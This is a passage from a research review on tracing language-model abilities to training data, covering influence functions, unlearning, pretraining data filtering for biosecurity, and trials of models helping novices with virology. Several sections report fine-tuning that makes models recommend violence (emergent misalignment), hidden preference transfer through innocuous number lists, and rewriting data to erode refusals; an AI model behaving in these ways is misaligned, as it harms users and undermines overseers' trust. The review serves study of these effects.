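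Some of the disagreement between groups is harmless. Methods based on shared words or embeddings look for textual support, so they need not match estimates of contribution. Schoenegger and Roth did no retraining, so their results can't show which method is right. But they warn that if the answer depends this much on the method, someone could choose a method to get the answer they want.

### Whether a rough ranking is good enough

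There is a good statistical argument that an attribution ranking can be useful without being exact. Suppose the scores have a correlation of only 0.27 with the documents' real effects. The tenth of documents with the highest scores will still have real effects that average about half a standard deviation above the mean. With thousands of documents, random errors mostly cancel out, so deleting that tenth should do far more than deleting a random tenth.

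Quirke and colleagues deleted the 10 percent of fine-tuning tokens that MAGIC had ranked as most helpful for a biosecurity test, then repeated the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they deleted a random 10 percent. The top of the ranking clearly contained text that mattered for the test, but this result doesn't show whether the order within it was right.

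Other deletion experiments have had weaker results. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on a model with 160 million parameters and a billion tokens of web text. Removing the top-ranked tenth of documents reduced toxic output by at most 10 percent. High-scoring documents often contained many common words and punctuation marks unrelated to toxicity.

A simple filter reduced toxicity more than influence scores did. When Coalson and colleagues replaced every document that an existing classifier rated as toxic, their main measure of toxicity fell by 39 percent. Removing half of all documents by influence score had reduced it by 33 percent. The filter had an advantage, since the same classifier also graded the model's output. Even so, anyone who proposes an influence-based audit should first check whether a keyword search or a classifier would find the same documents.

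The token-level method, which also used a training penalty, subtracted each token's influence on harmless text and reduced the same measure by 82 percent. Tokens chosen with the smallest model worked about as well for models with a billion parameters. The rankings of the arithmetic blocks, by contrast, did not hold when the random seed changed. Toxic wording is recognisable on its own, so the method may select much the same passages whichever model it uses.

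Results for fine-tuning data have been similarly disappointing. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried many attribution methods on habits that OLMo models show after fine-tuning, such as putting text in bold or telling users that their feelings are valid. Filtering out the suspect examples and retraining usually had little effect. A reader's quick replication, posted under the article, suggested that removing bold type from the right examples does help. But it also failed to reproduce one of Rosser and Lee's starting measurements, so the question is unsettled.

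*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) may explain how a ranking can find relevant data but poorly predict the effect of deleting it. The researchers studied when four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters decline to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5 percent of fine-tuning examples estimated to strengthen this behaviour most, and the 2.5 percent estimated to weaken it most. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had small, erratic effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

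Luo and colleagues then kept the questions in those examples but rewrote the answers. This changed the models' behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and much more than rewriting random examples did. They saw the same contrast in refusals of harmful requests. On one benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score started at 0.84. It fell to 0.42 when they rewrote the most helpful examples to encourage compliance, and to 0.63 when they rewrote random examples in the same way. Deleting the most helpful examples lowered it only to 0.83.

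These results support part of the defenders' reply. A developer can use an imperfect ranking to choose which examples to rewrite, and an auditor can use one to choose which documents to read. But rewriting adds new content to the data, whereas an auditor wants to know what the existing content contributed. The statistical argument assumes that the effects of individual examples add up, which they may not if the model can learn the same thing from the remaining examples. It also assumes that errors are independent. If a method overrates every document with numbered steps and quantities, the errors won't cancel out across thousands of laboratory protocols, and the method will overstate the contribution of the whole collection.

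A regulator could sensibly use a ranking to choose a few collections to investigate, then test each one by retraining the model without it. The regulator should compare each retrained model with one trained without an equal amount of randomly chosen text, since removing any text may change the score.

### The size of the models tested

All this evidence comes from small models or short training runs. The comparison of four methods involved fine-tuning a model with 124 million parameters. Deng and colleagues' largest model had a billion parameters, and they fine-tuned it on 512 examples. Quirke and colleagues and Luo and colleagues used models with up to 7 billion parameters, but at that size they only did fine-tuning.

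Two of the experiments on language models covered a whole training run from scratch, and in both, the scores poorly predicted the effect of deleting training data. Lee and colleagues trained a model with 86 million parameters on a billion tokens, and Coalson and colleagues trained one with 160 million parameters on four passes through a billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining data was nearly 6,000 times as large as either dataset.

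None of these studies checks influence scores by repeating a frontier model's full pretraining without some of the data, so they provide no error rate for attribution at that scale, which a court might ask for. Cost is an obstacle, since 400 retrainings would cost about $1.1 billion at Olmo 3's price and tens of billions for a leading commercial model.

Matlin and colleagues, who want developers to use attribution to guide pretraining, suggest two checks that take less compute. A developer can compare the estimates with the results of retraining a small model, or continue pretraining from saved checkpoints with different data. But a small model may answer the virology questions at close to the guessing rate, which leaves hardly any ability to attribute. Continuing from a late checkpoint avoids that problem, but by then the model may already have learned from the journals most of what it could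 learn from the protocols.

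## Tracing a general skill rather than a fact

The regulator suspected the laboratory protocols because the benchmark was about virology. This assumes that a model gets an ability from documents about the ability's subject. The assumption holds fairly well for rare facts, but when researchers traced more general skills, they mostly found sources other than documents about the skill's subject. A model can also gain some abilities without training on any document that contains them.

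### Influential documents without the answer in them

Facts should be easier to trace than general skills. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* used TrackStar to search the whole C4 corpus for the passages that most influenced a model's answers about 5,415 facts, such as the country a college is in. At least one of the top ten passages stated the fact in 51.5 percent of cases, compared with 84.5 percent for an ordinary keyword search. But when the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on each passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.1 percentage points, and the keyword search's passages by only 0.8.

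The passages that influenced the model most were often not the ones a reader would cite. For a question about one person's native language, the most influential passage gave only a birthplace, Amsterdam, from which a model could guess Dutch. The model also correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The most influential passage for that answer was about a political scientist with the same first name, so the model may have guessed the city from the name.

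The extra training step measures how a finished model changes when it is trained on a passage once more. By then, the model may have long since absorbed the passage from which it first learned the fact. The gap also narrowed with larger models and longer training, because more of the influential passages then stated the fact. It may be even narrower in today's models, which are far larger than the 8-billion-parameter model in this experiment.

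In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 step by step, finding the slope of a line or solving an equation for *x*. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents 55 percent of the time with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. For the reasoning questions it almost never did, even when the answer was elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

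The top documents for reasoning questions often contained a method for solving them. For most of the slope questions, several of the top 100 documents showed how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in code. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, as one would expect if the model had learned a procedure. Different factual questions mostly had different influential documents. Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones.

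Computer code was heavily overrepresented among the documents ranked most helpful and most harmful for reasoning. That fits the experiment by Lee and colleagues in which a model pretrained on code learned arithmetic better than one pretrained on web text. Someone who searched the training data only for arithmetic would have missed the code.

Ruis and colleagues checked their influence scores by removing fine-tuning examples and retraining. They did not repeat the pretraining without the top documents, which would have been a much harder test. The tasks were also at school level, and each required the same procedure with new numbers. A harder problem may need several procedures at once, which would probably spread the influence over even more documents.

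### A map of where reasoning came from

If single documents matter so little, it may be better to attribute an ability to a whole region of the corpus. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, tried this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3:

1. They removed duplicates from the pretraining data, which left 1.26 billion documents. Classifiers then gave most of these one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, making 576 groups, such as academic writing about health.
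2. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each group, for a total of 5.68 million documents and about 10.5 billion tokens.
3. For each of four benchmarks, they averaged the gradients of the correct answers into a single query and scored every sampled document with TrackStar.
4. They averaged the document scores within each group.

The whole project, including the tests described below, took about 37,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, or roughly $110,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The researchers' main idea was to average scores across documents, because they considered the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret. However, averaging can't remove an error shared by every document in a particular format.

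The four benchmarks separated the subject of a test from the kind of thinking it needs. SocialIQA has questions about everyday situations, such as how someone will probably feel after an argument. ARC-Challenge has similar kinds of questions about school science. The other two were sets of exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, one on social sciences and one on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

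A benchmark's subject did not determine which parts of the corpus it drew on. SocialIQA and the social science exams both cover social subjects, but their scores across the 576 groups had a correlation of only 0.06. The social science exams correlated much more strongly with the two science benchmarks, and correlations among those three ranged from 0.53 to 0.86. (Parts of the paper put the lower end at 0.76, but only 0.53 fits its other statistics.) All three got their highest scores from technical documentation, averaged over every topic. News articles scored below average on all four benchmarks.

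The top group for SocialIQA was customer-support pages about literature. These are about 245 words long, and many are questions and answers for book clubs. The group scored 16 standard deviations above the average for SocialIQA and well below average for both sets of exam questions. Creative writing was close to neutral, though it might seem a more natural place to learn about people.

Customer support was the highest-scoring format for SocialIQA, averaging 1.07 across the 24 topics, but without the literature pages the average would be 0.42, about the same as for technical documentation. Like the benchmark, the pages are short and conversational, so some of their influence may come from their style rather than from anything they teach about people.

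A group with a high average may still have supplied little of the ability. The literature support pages make up only about one token in 200,000 of the classified text. Matlin and colleagues sampled small and large groups equally, because a proportional sample would have left many small groups with too few documents to measure. Their map therefore shows how much a typical document of each kind helps. To estimate how much of a score came from a licensed collection, a regulator would also have to consider how much of that text the model trained on.

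The method will also produce a map for an ability the model doesn't have. Matlin and colleagues included questions about justice as an example of a test the model fails, and the highest-scoring group for those questions was tables and other structured data about industry. They therefore checked whether the model beat guessing on a test before treating the map as evidence of where an ability came from.

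### What happened when the model forgot

Matlin and colleagues then tested the map by unlearning, which means changing a trained model to behave as if it had not learned certain data. For each topic, they took the 200 documents with the highest scores for a benchmark and trained a small add-on that made the model worse at predicting them while preserving its predictions on other topics. They normally stopped when the model predicted the documents as poorly as it had originally predicted scrambled versions of them. They did the same with random documents from the same topic and compared the drops in accuracy, using 24 topics and three random seeds.

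| Benchmark | Accuracy before unlearning | Extra loss from forgetting high-scoring documents, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social reasoning) | 80.3% | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM (science knowledge) | 59.7% | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences (social knowledge) | 75.2% | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | 83.4% | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

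The map clearly passed this test only for social reasoning. For STEM knowledge, one statistical test found an effect and another did not, and the result for social science is indistinguishable from zero. For science reasoning, the result was the opposite of what the map predicted: forgetting the supposedly most helpful documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones. Even the clear result for social reasoning is small. SocialIQA questions have three options, so the extra loss is about 3 percent of the model's margin over guessing.

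The paper's first version describes the two sets of documents as equal in size, but a data page from the researchers' laboratory, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), lists 200 high-scoring documents and 1,000 random ones. The SocialIQA result could be stronger if fewer documents did more damage, but the number of documents may itself change how unlearning disturbs a model, so a comparison with equal sets would be more convincing.

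The researchers also tried to damage one ability while sparing the other three. For each benchmark, they chose the topic with the highest influence score and unlearned its most influential documents. On three benchmarks, they could compare this with unlearning the most influential documents from any topic, and restricting unlearning to one topic was more selective on at most one of them. They concluded that influence scores imperfectly predict how much damage unlearning will do. They worked with whole topics rather than the 576 finer groups, so they never tested the literature support pages by themselves.

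Unlearning documents is also a different experiment from leaving them out of training. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the word "unlearning" only when the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data. Matlin and colleagues had no retrained model to compare with. If a developer had deleted 200 of the 1.26 billion documents before training, the scores would almost certainly have been the same. Unlearning them had a measurable effect because it pushes the model away from features the documents share with many others. So the SocialIQA result is evidence that this kind of text matters to the ability, but not that the model learned the ability from those 200 documents.

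In August 2026, Matlin and colleagues added results for two other open models, Comma and DCLM-Baseline, which have different training data. Unlearning high-scoring documents again selectively damaged both models, but the maps were different, so a regulator couldn't use a map of an open model to explain a commercial one. The method may work on the commercial model too, but the regulator would need that model's parameters and training data.

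### Conclusions that no document states

A model can also learn something that none of its training documents contains. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a language model only on distances between known cities and one unnamed city. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers wanted to know whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by censoring its training data, since hints may remain scattered across other documents even after developers remove every explicit statement.

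Removal tests work poorly in such a case. On a flat map, the distances from almost any three known cities determine the position of a fourth. If a perfect reasoner had 50 such distances, deleting any one of them, or nearly any 47, would not change its answer. Removing one document at a time would therefore give every document a contribution of zero. Searching for the word "Paris" would also find nothing.

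One document can also affect how much a model learns from another. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments in which models learned more from sources that other training examples had shown to be reliable. Part of the credit for a model learning a fact may therefore belong to documents that never mention the fact but led the model to rely on the source that does.

Suppose one document names A's father and another names the father's teacher. A model that knows both facts may still fail to name the teacher of A's father unless it writes out the steps. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn to combine facts without writing out the steps, but only with a lot of training data. Such questions are much easier when the model does write them out, so a model that reasons before it answers can probably combine many more facts. An auditor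 would then have to trace both the facts and the skill of combining them.

### Abilities that come from another model

A distilled model learns from a teacher model, so tracing its abilities to their source means going back through the teacher's training run as well. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to make the model forget it. The model might refuse every question in that dataset and still be better at mathematics in general for having trained on it. To check whether the influence is gone, Yoon and colleagues would test the model on new problems and compare it with one trained without that reasoning.

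That comparison measures what the teacher's outputs contributed to the student, but not where the teacher learned to produce them. Suppose the protocols raised a teacher's virology score by 6 points, and its answers later raised a student's score by 10. Those two numbers aren't enough to calculate the protocols' contribution to the student, because the student may have learned from answers that the protocols didn't improve. A direct test would be to retrain the teacher without the protocols, have it write new answers, and train the student on those. If the two models belong to different companies, both companies would have to cooperate.

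A student model can learn something that its teacher's outputs don't contain. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60 percent of its answers, up from 12 percent before the fine-tuning. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student started from different base models. A small experiment with image classifiers tested an ability rather than a preference, and a student learned to recognise many handwritten digits after training only on a teacher's responses to random noise.

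A human reviewer or a keyword search would find nothing suspicious in those number lists. Gradient-based attribution might do better, because it scores a text by its effect on the parameters rather than by its meaning. But even if it gave the lists high scores, an auditor could not tell from their content why they mattered, because the explanation would be in the teacher model's history.

### Abilities that come from practice

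Reinforcement learning can produce large gains from a model's own attempts. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained a base model mainly by rewarding correct final answers, without giving it any worked solutions. The model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

An auditor could still investigate where such a gain came from by using a method like TracIn to estimate how much each attempt helped with the query. This would produce a list of useful exercises, which the auditor could check by repeating the training without one type of exercise. The source would then be a set of problems and a program that grades answers, and neither would have to contain the knowledge that makes the ability dangerous.

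Researchers disagree about how much of the ability comes from reinforcement training. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, the base models solved at least as many problems, which suggests that the training had mostly made existing skills more reliable. If that is right, much of the ability still comes from pretraining data. However, these were early models, and longer training on more varied tasks may teach models more.

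### Tracing a bad tendency

Attribution has worked well on emergent misalignment, a behaviour that is nothing like the training data that causes it. It occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The model might recommend violence, for example, although nobody trained it on violent text.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets. Half the examples in each were harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to school mathematics problems. They scored every example with several attribution methods and retrained the models on different selections of examples. Another language model graded how "evil" the models' answers were, from 0 to 100.

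Removing the highest-scoring examples made the models substantially less evil, which confirmed that the rankings had found examples that caused the behaviour. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could make the models more evil than training on the whole dataset. For instance, the full set of insecure code led to an evil score of about 1, while a selected part led to a score roughly ten times as high.

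The mathematics dataset shows why searching by topic isn't enough. A quick method that looks for examples resembling the model's internal representation of evil sometimes failed completely on this dataset, presumably because nothing in a wrong sum is overtly evil. The gradient-based methods were more reliable. On a dataset of real conversations, however, the quick method did best. Fine-tuning on all the conversations raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 percent that the quick method rated safest gave a score of 0.8, without making the model worse at following instructions.

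These conditions favoured attribution because the datasets were small, half the examples in the main tests were deliberately bad, and retraining took little compute. Rosser and Lee had much less success when they filtered real fine-tuning data for habits such as using bold type.

A tendency is also different from an ability. The original models could presumably already write a villain's lines, and fine-tuning changed how readily they did so. A small set of examples can cause that kind of change, and an auditor can find the set. Teaching a model virology from nothing with a small set would be much harder. If a few hundred fine-tuning examples made a model good at virology questions, they probably led it to use knowledge it already had.

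### Which abilities have a source that can be found

An auditor has the best chance of tracing specific knowledge that few documents teach, such as an obscure measurement or an unusual laboratory technique. If only one collection of documents describes the technique, removing that collection from the training data should remove most of the model's knowledge of it. Each document matters less as more of them describe the technique, and for a widely known fact, the only accurate answer may be that it came from thousands of web pages.

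An auditor tracing a general skill can usually identify, at most, a kind of text that contributed to it. Technical documentation seems to help with exam questions on many subjects, and code seems to help with mathematics. This is useful to a developer choosing training data, but it doesn't identify anyone in particular for a regulator to question. A developer also couldn't easily remove the skill by removing the text, because the same documents support many things that people want a model to do.

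An ability acquired late in training may be easier to trace than one from pretraining if the auditor looks for the right kind of source, such as a fine-tuning set, a teacher model or a collection of graded exercises. Later stages use much less data than pretraining, so developers can sometimes repeat a stage without the suspected source, though this won't show what pretraining contributed to the ability.

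A benchmark usually combines several of these cases. Some virology questions require only a fact, while others require the model to interpret an experiment absent from its training data. Averaging them into a single query would hide this difference, so the regulator should group the questions by type and run attribution on each group separately. The protocols might be a major source of the answers about laboratory technique but have almost no measurable effect on the rest.

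## The case of biological weapons knowledge

Developers want to keep weapons-related biology out of their models, so researchers have tested where such knowledge comes from more directly than they have for most abilities. Several teams have compared models trained with and without the relevant data. This takes far more compute than calculating influence scores, which are only estimates, but it measures the data's contribution. In every case, though, the teams measured harmless knowledge that they think accompanies the dangerous kind.

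### What the WMDP biology questions measure

Most of the work on language models uses the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. Its questions cover six topics, ranging from bioterrorism to the viral vectors that researchers use to carry genes into cells. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, point out that the questions test factual knowledge and don't directly evaluate a model's ability to help with a weapon. WMDP doesn't test whether a model can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment or work through a long task with software tools, though someone trying to build a weapon might want help with either.

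A model can also get many of the answers right without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. A perfect attribution method would therefore attribute part of a model's score to any text that taught it to prefer long answers.

O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the test. For the first, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. Instead, they measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and check whether the right answer has the highest.

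### Training without the text

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data filtered to remove documents on the benchmark's subjects. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents that accompany WMDP. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the pretraining data. Less strict versions passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept many of them in the data.

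On the multiple-choice version, the unfiltered model scored 43 percent and the four filtered models scored between 34 and 37 percent. On the version with separate answers, the unfiltered model scored 36 percent and the filtered models scored between 24 and 27 percent, about the same as guessing. Average scores on four tests of general ability hardly changed.

The two tests give different estimates of how much the text contributed. Removing it cut the model's margin over guessing by between a third and a half on the multiple-choice test, and eliminated nearly all of that margin on the other. The filtered models may have worked out some multiple-choice answers from general biology or from test-taking strategies unrelated to biology. An auditor who reported only one test could make the text look like either a minor source of the ability or almost the only one, depending on which test they chose.

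Either way, the researchers tested removal across the whole of pretraining, which gives stronger causal evidence than an influence score. They didn't have to assume that the effects of documents add up, or that an estimate based on a small change holds for a large one. They also targeted the whole category at once. If a journal article and a web page contained the same facts, the filter had a chance of catching both, and when it did, neither copy could mask the effect of removing the other.

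One weakness of the comparison is that it included only one unfiltered model, although all four filtered models scored well below it. Another is that the filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text to reach the same number of tokens, so part of the change could come from training on less science. In the last 50 billion tokens of one filtered model's training, the researchers replaced some of the deleted documents with ones the classifier had judged harmless, to keep the share of science about the same. That model still had the lowest multiple-choice score of all, which makes this explanation less likely.

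For the regulator with three corpora, the main problem is that the category spans all three. The strict filter would probably have deleted most of the laboratory protocols, the virology articles in the journals and the matching pages of the web crawl, and the lower score would not show which of them mattered. The list of terms also came from documents chosen to go with the benchmark. Text about the benchmark's subjects helps a model pass the benchmark, as one would expect, but it is useful to know by how much.

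The regulator could learn more from the same design if the developer trained one more model on the filtered data with only the protocols added back. If the score recovered, the protocols alone would be enough to produce the ability, even if the journals would have been enough too. Removing only the protocols from the full data can't show this, because the model could still learn the ability from the journals.

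### Whether the knowledge was really absent

A model can score low on a test and still have the knowledge, because post-training can suppress knowledge that a little further training often restores. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained their filtered models further on text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as models protected only by post-training methods. The most likely explanation is that the filtered models had never acquired the knowledge. This is the best evidence in the literature that a model would lack some knowledge without a certain kind of text, but it doesn't show that the same is true of one publisher's collection.

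Filtering has worked less well against bad tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from the training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on more precise behaviours. A model needs particular facts to answer a technical question, and only a small part of its training data contains them, but it can be rude without knowing any particular facts.

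The models in this experiment were weak. The researchers trained them only until they passed 50 percent on the original WMDP biology questions, four points better than always picking the longest answer. Today's leading models know far more general biology and reason before they answer, so they might reconstruct facts that a filter had removed. However, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering worked better on larger models, in experiments that used medicine as a harmless stand-in. With filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, needed 7,000 times as much computing to learn the same amount of medicine. It is not known whether this trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

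### A developer's own filter

Several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues looked at these statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how well the filtering had worked.

In August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one with the flagged text and one without. They topped up the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of examples. With filtering, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant drop on general knowledge, science or code. They describe the models' size only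 as "medium".

| Models and test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Margin over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0–36.8% | 35–50% |
| 6.9 billion parameters, answers judged separately | 36.3% | 24.4–26.8% | 84–100% |
| Anthropic's medium-sized models, multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, since the filters, models and questions all differed. But in both multiple-choice tests, removing the text that the researchers considered dangerous eliminated at most half of the models' advantage over random guessing.

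Chen and colleagues also found that a document's content can be a poor guide to what it contributes. They tested several classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by a language model. The most accurate was a large model given a written description of harmful content. It needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they used it as a second check after a classifier that needed less. Filtering with the first classifier alone lowered the weapons score, but filtering with both raised it slightly. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones used to test the classifiers.

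An auditor who had experts read the corpus and mark the dangerous documents could make the same mistake. The experts might agree completely and still miss the text that the model learned the capability from. Chen and colleagues suggest using influence functions to choose what to filter in future, which would use attribution to find such text. Someone would still have to retrain the model to test whether the right text had been filtered.

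### Ranking text inside the category

Quirke and colleagues have tried something close to this. They fine-tuned a strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* on 130 million tokens, about 85 percent from the documents that accompany WMDP and the rest from text used late in the model's original training. MAGIC ranked these tokens by its estimate of how much each one helped with the stricter multiple-choice questions. This is the run in which deleting the top 10 percent of tokens raised the loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10 percent.

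Starting from a filtered model was sensible because it knew little about the subject beforehand, so most of what it learned had to come from text that the researchers could rank. Random tokens were also a stronger comparison than they seem, because most of them came from the same hazard-related documents. The ranking separated helpful from unhelpful text within one subject, which a simple search by topic can't do.

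The effect is modest. A rise of 0.062 in the loss means the typical probability of the right answer fell by about 6 percent, for example from 40 percent to 37.6 percent. The experiment doesn't show whether a method that needs less compute, such as a classifier that picks out technical passages, would have found equally useful tokens.

The case study suggests that once a developer has isolated a body of suspect text, attribution may help to show which parts of it matter. It does not show that attribution can find weapons-related text in a pretraining corpus. About 110 million of the 130 million tokens in the case study were already about the subject, whereas even the strictest filter flagged fewer than one document in ten in the same model's pretraining. The pretraining run was also more than 4,000 times as long, and the arithmetic experiments showed that MAGIC can break down over full training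 runs even on much smaller models.

Work of this kind produces evidence that researchers are reluctant to publish. A list of the passages that most improve a model's score on weapons-related questions would also show someone with bad intentions what to read. Quirke and colleagues kept their final artifacts private, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents that their filter had removed. Both decisions seem right, but they prevent outsiders from checking whether the filter removed the right documents. An audit for a regulator would face the same restriction, and the accused publisher might not be allowed to see all the evidence against it.

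### Models trained on proteins and DNA

Biologists also use models that train on protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Developers left some viral data out of the training data for two well-known ones as a precaution. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, trained without a large set of viral proteins. Evo 2, a DNA model, trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals.

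*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into levels with increasingly strict access rules. It cites ESM3 and Evo 2, two models trained without some virus data, as evidence that the kind of data shapes what a model can do. ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related benchmarks after the exclusion, and Evo 2 did poorly on tests about viruses that infect humans. The paper acknowledges that its levels assume a close link between what a dataset contains and what a model learns from it, and says this should be tested by training models with and without particular datasets.

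The evidence from ESM3 is better than the evidence from Evo 2. Nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so its low scores might partly reflect the difficulty of the tests. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap and provides that kind of comparison for protein models. The team, two of whom also co-wrote the access proposal, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on all the data and others without the proteins of human-infecting viruses or without larger groups, up to all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms.

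In one test, the models predicted how changes to a protein would affect it, and the researchers compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. For the largest model, leaving viral proteins out of the training data lowered the average rank correlation by 0.124 on viral proteins and left it about the same on other proteins. The smaller models, with up to 150 million parameters, showed no statistically significant loss on this test.

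That difference is a problem for auditing a large model by experimenting on a small one. An auditor who tested only the small models would have concluded that viral data contributed nothing, when it contributed substantially to the model that people would use.

In a model with 650 million parameters, excluding some viral families mostly hurt predictions about those families and had little effect on others. In the largest model, a single family accounted for about 78 percent of the total loss on one measure. Saying that viral data contributed to viral predictions is therefore true on average but would be badly misleading about most individual families. Widening the filter to remove about 42 times as many entries increased the damage to predictions about viral proteins by a factor of only 1.6.

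Attribution is much easier here than for a language model trained on the web. Members of a viral family resemble each other, and these models seem to need examples from a family to predict it well, so a search by subject would find most of the data that matters. Retraining is also affordable. One run of Maiwald and colleagues' largest model would cost roughly $20,000, by a common rule of thumb and at the rental price for computing that they assume. A regulator investigating a model of that size could order the removal test without using influence scores, and could repeat it to measure chance differences between runs. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so they couldn't separate small effects from chance with much confidence.

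The effect of exclusion was reversible, since further training on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) developed a set of tests called BioRiskEval and also found that excluding viral data is an incomplete safeguard. These results are a reason to be careful about claiming that a model "would lack" an ability without certain data, because data can contribute a great deal to a model's performance even when the model could reach that performance in other ways.

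None of these results measures danger. Maiwald and colleagues describe their tests as proxies and note that no benchmark yet connects them to biological risk. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a later article on BioRiskEval by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, adds that Evo 2's predictions about mutations had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real effects, which is far too weak for reliable misuse.

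### From a score to help in the laboratory

Even if the regulator proved that the protocols raised the virology score by six points, it would still have to show that the increase would help anyone do anything in practice. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to contain false information, then trained filtered models on the result, expecting this to reduce their knowledge further. Instead, training on the false papers often raised the benchmark score. The researchers think that text that resembled biology helped the models guess. A removal test would correctly show that the false papers contributed to the score, even though nobody could have learned to make anything from them.

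Trials with people provide the most direct evidence of how much language models help in practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the models' biosecurity classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent).

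So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. People with language models got further through most of the intermediate steps, and in a pooled analysis of all the tasks they were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed as the other group. That estimate has an uncertainty range of 0.74 (a moderate disadvantage) to 2.62 (a large advantage). Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

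These results are hard to reconcile with the models' test scores. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories on which the best model scored 43.8 percent, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1 percent. Judging by that test, one would have expected the models to help beginners a great deal.

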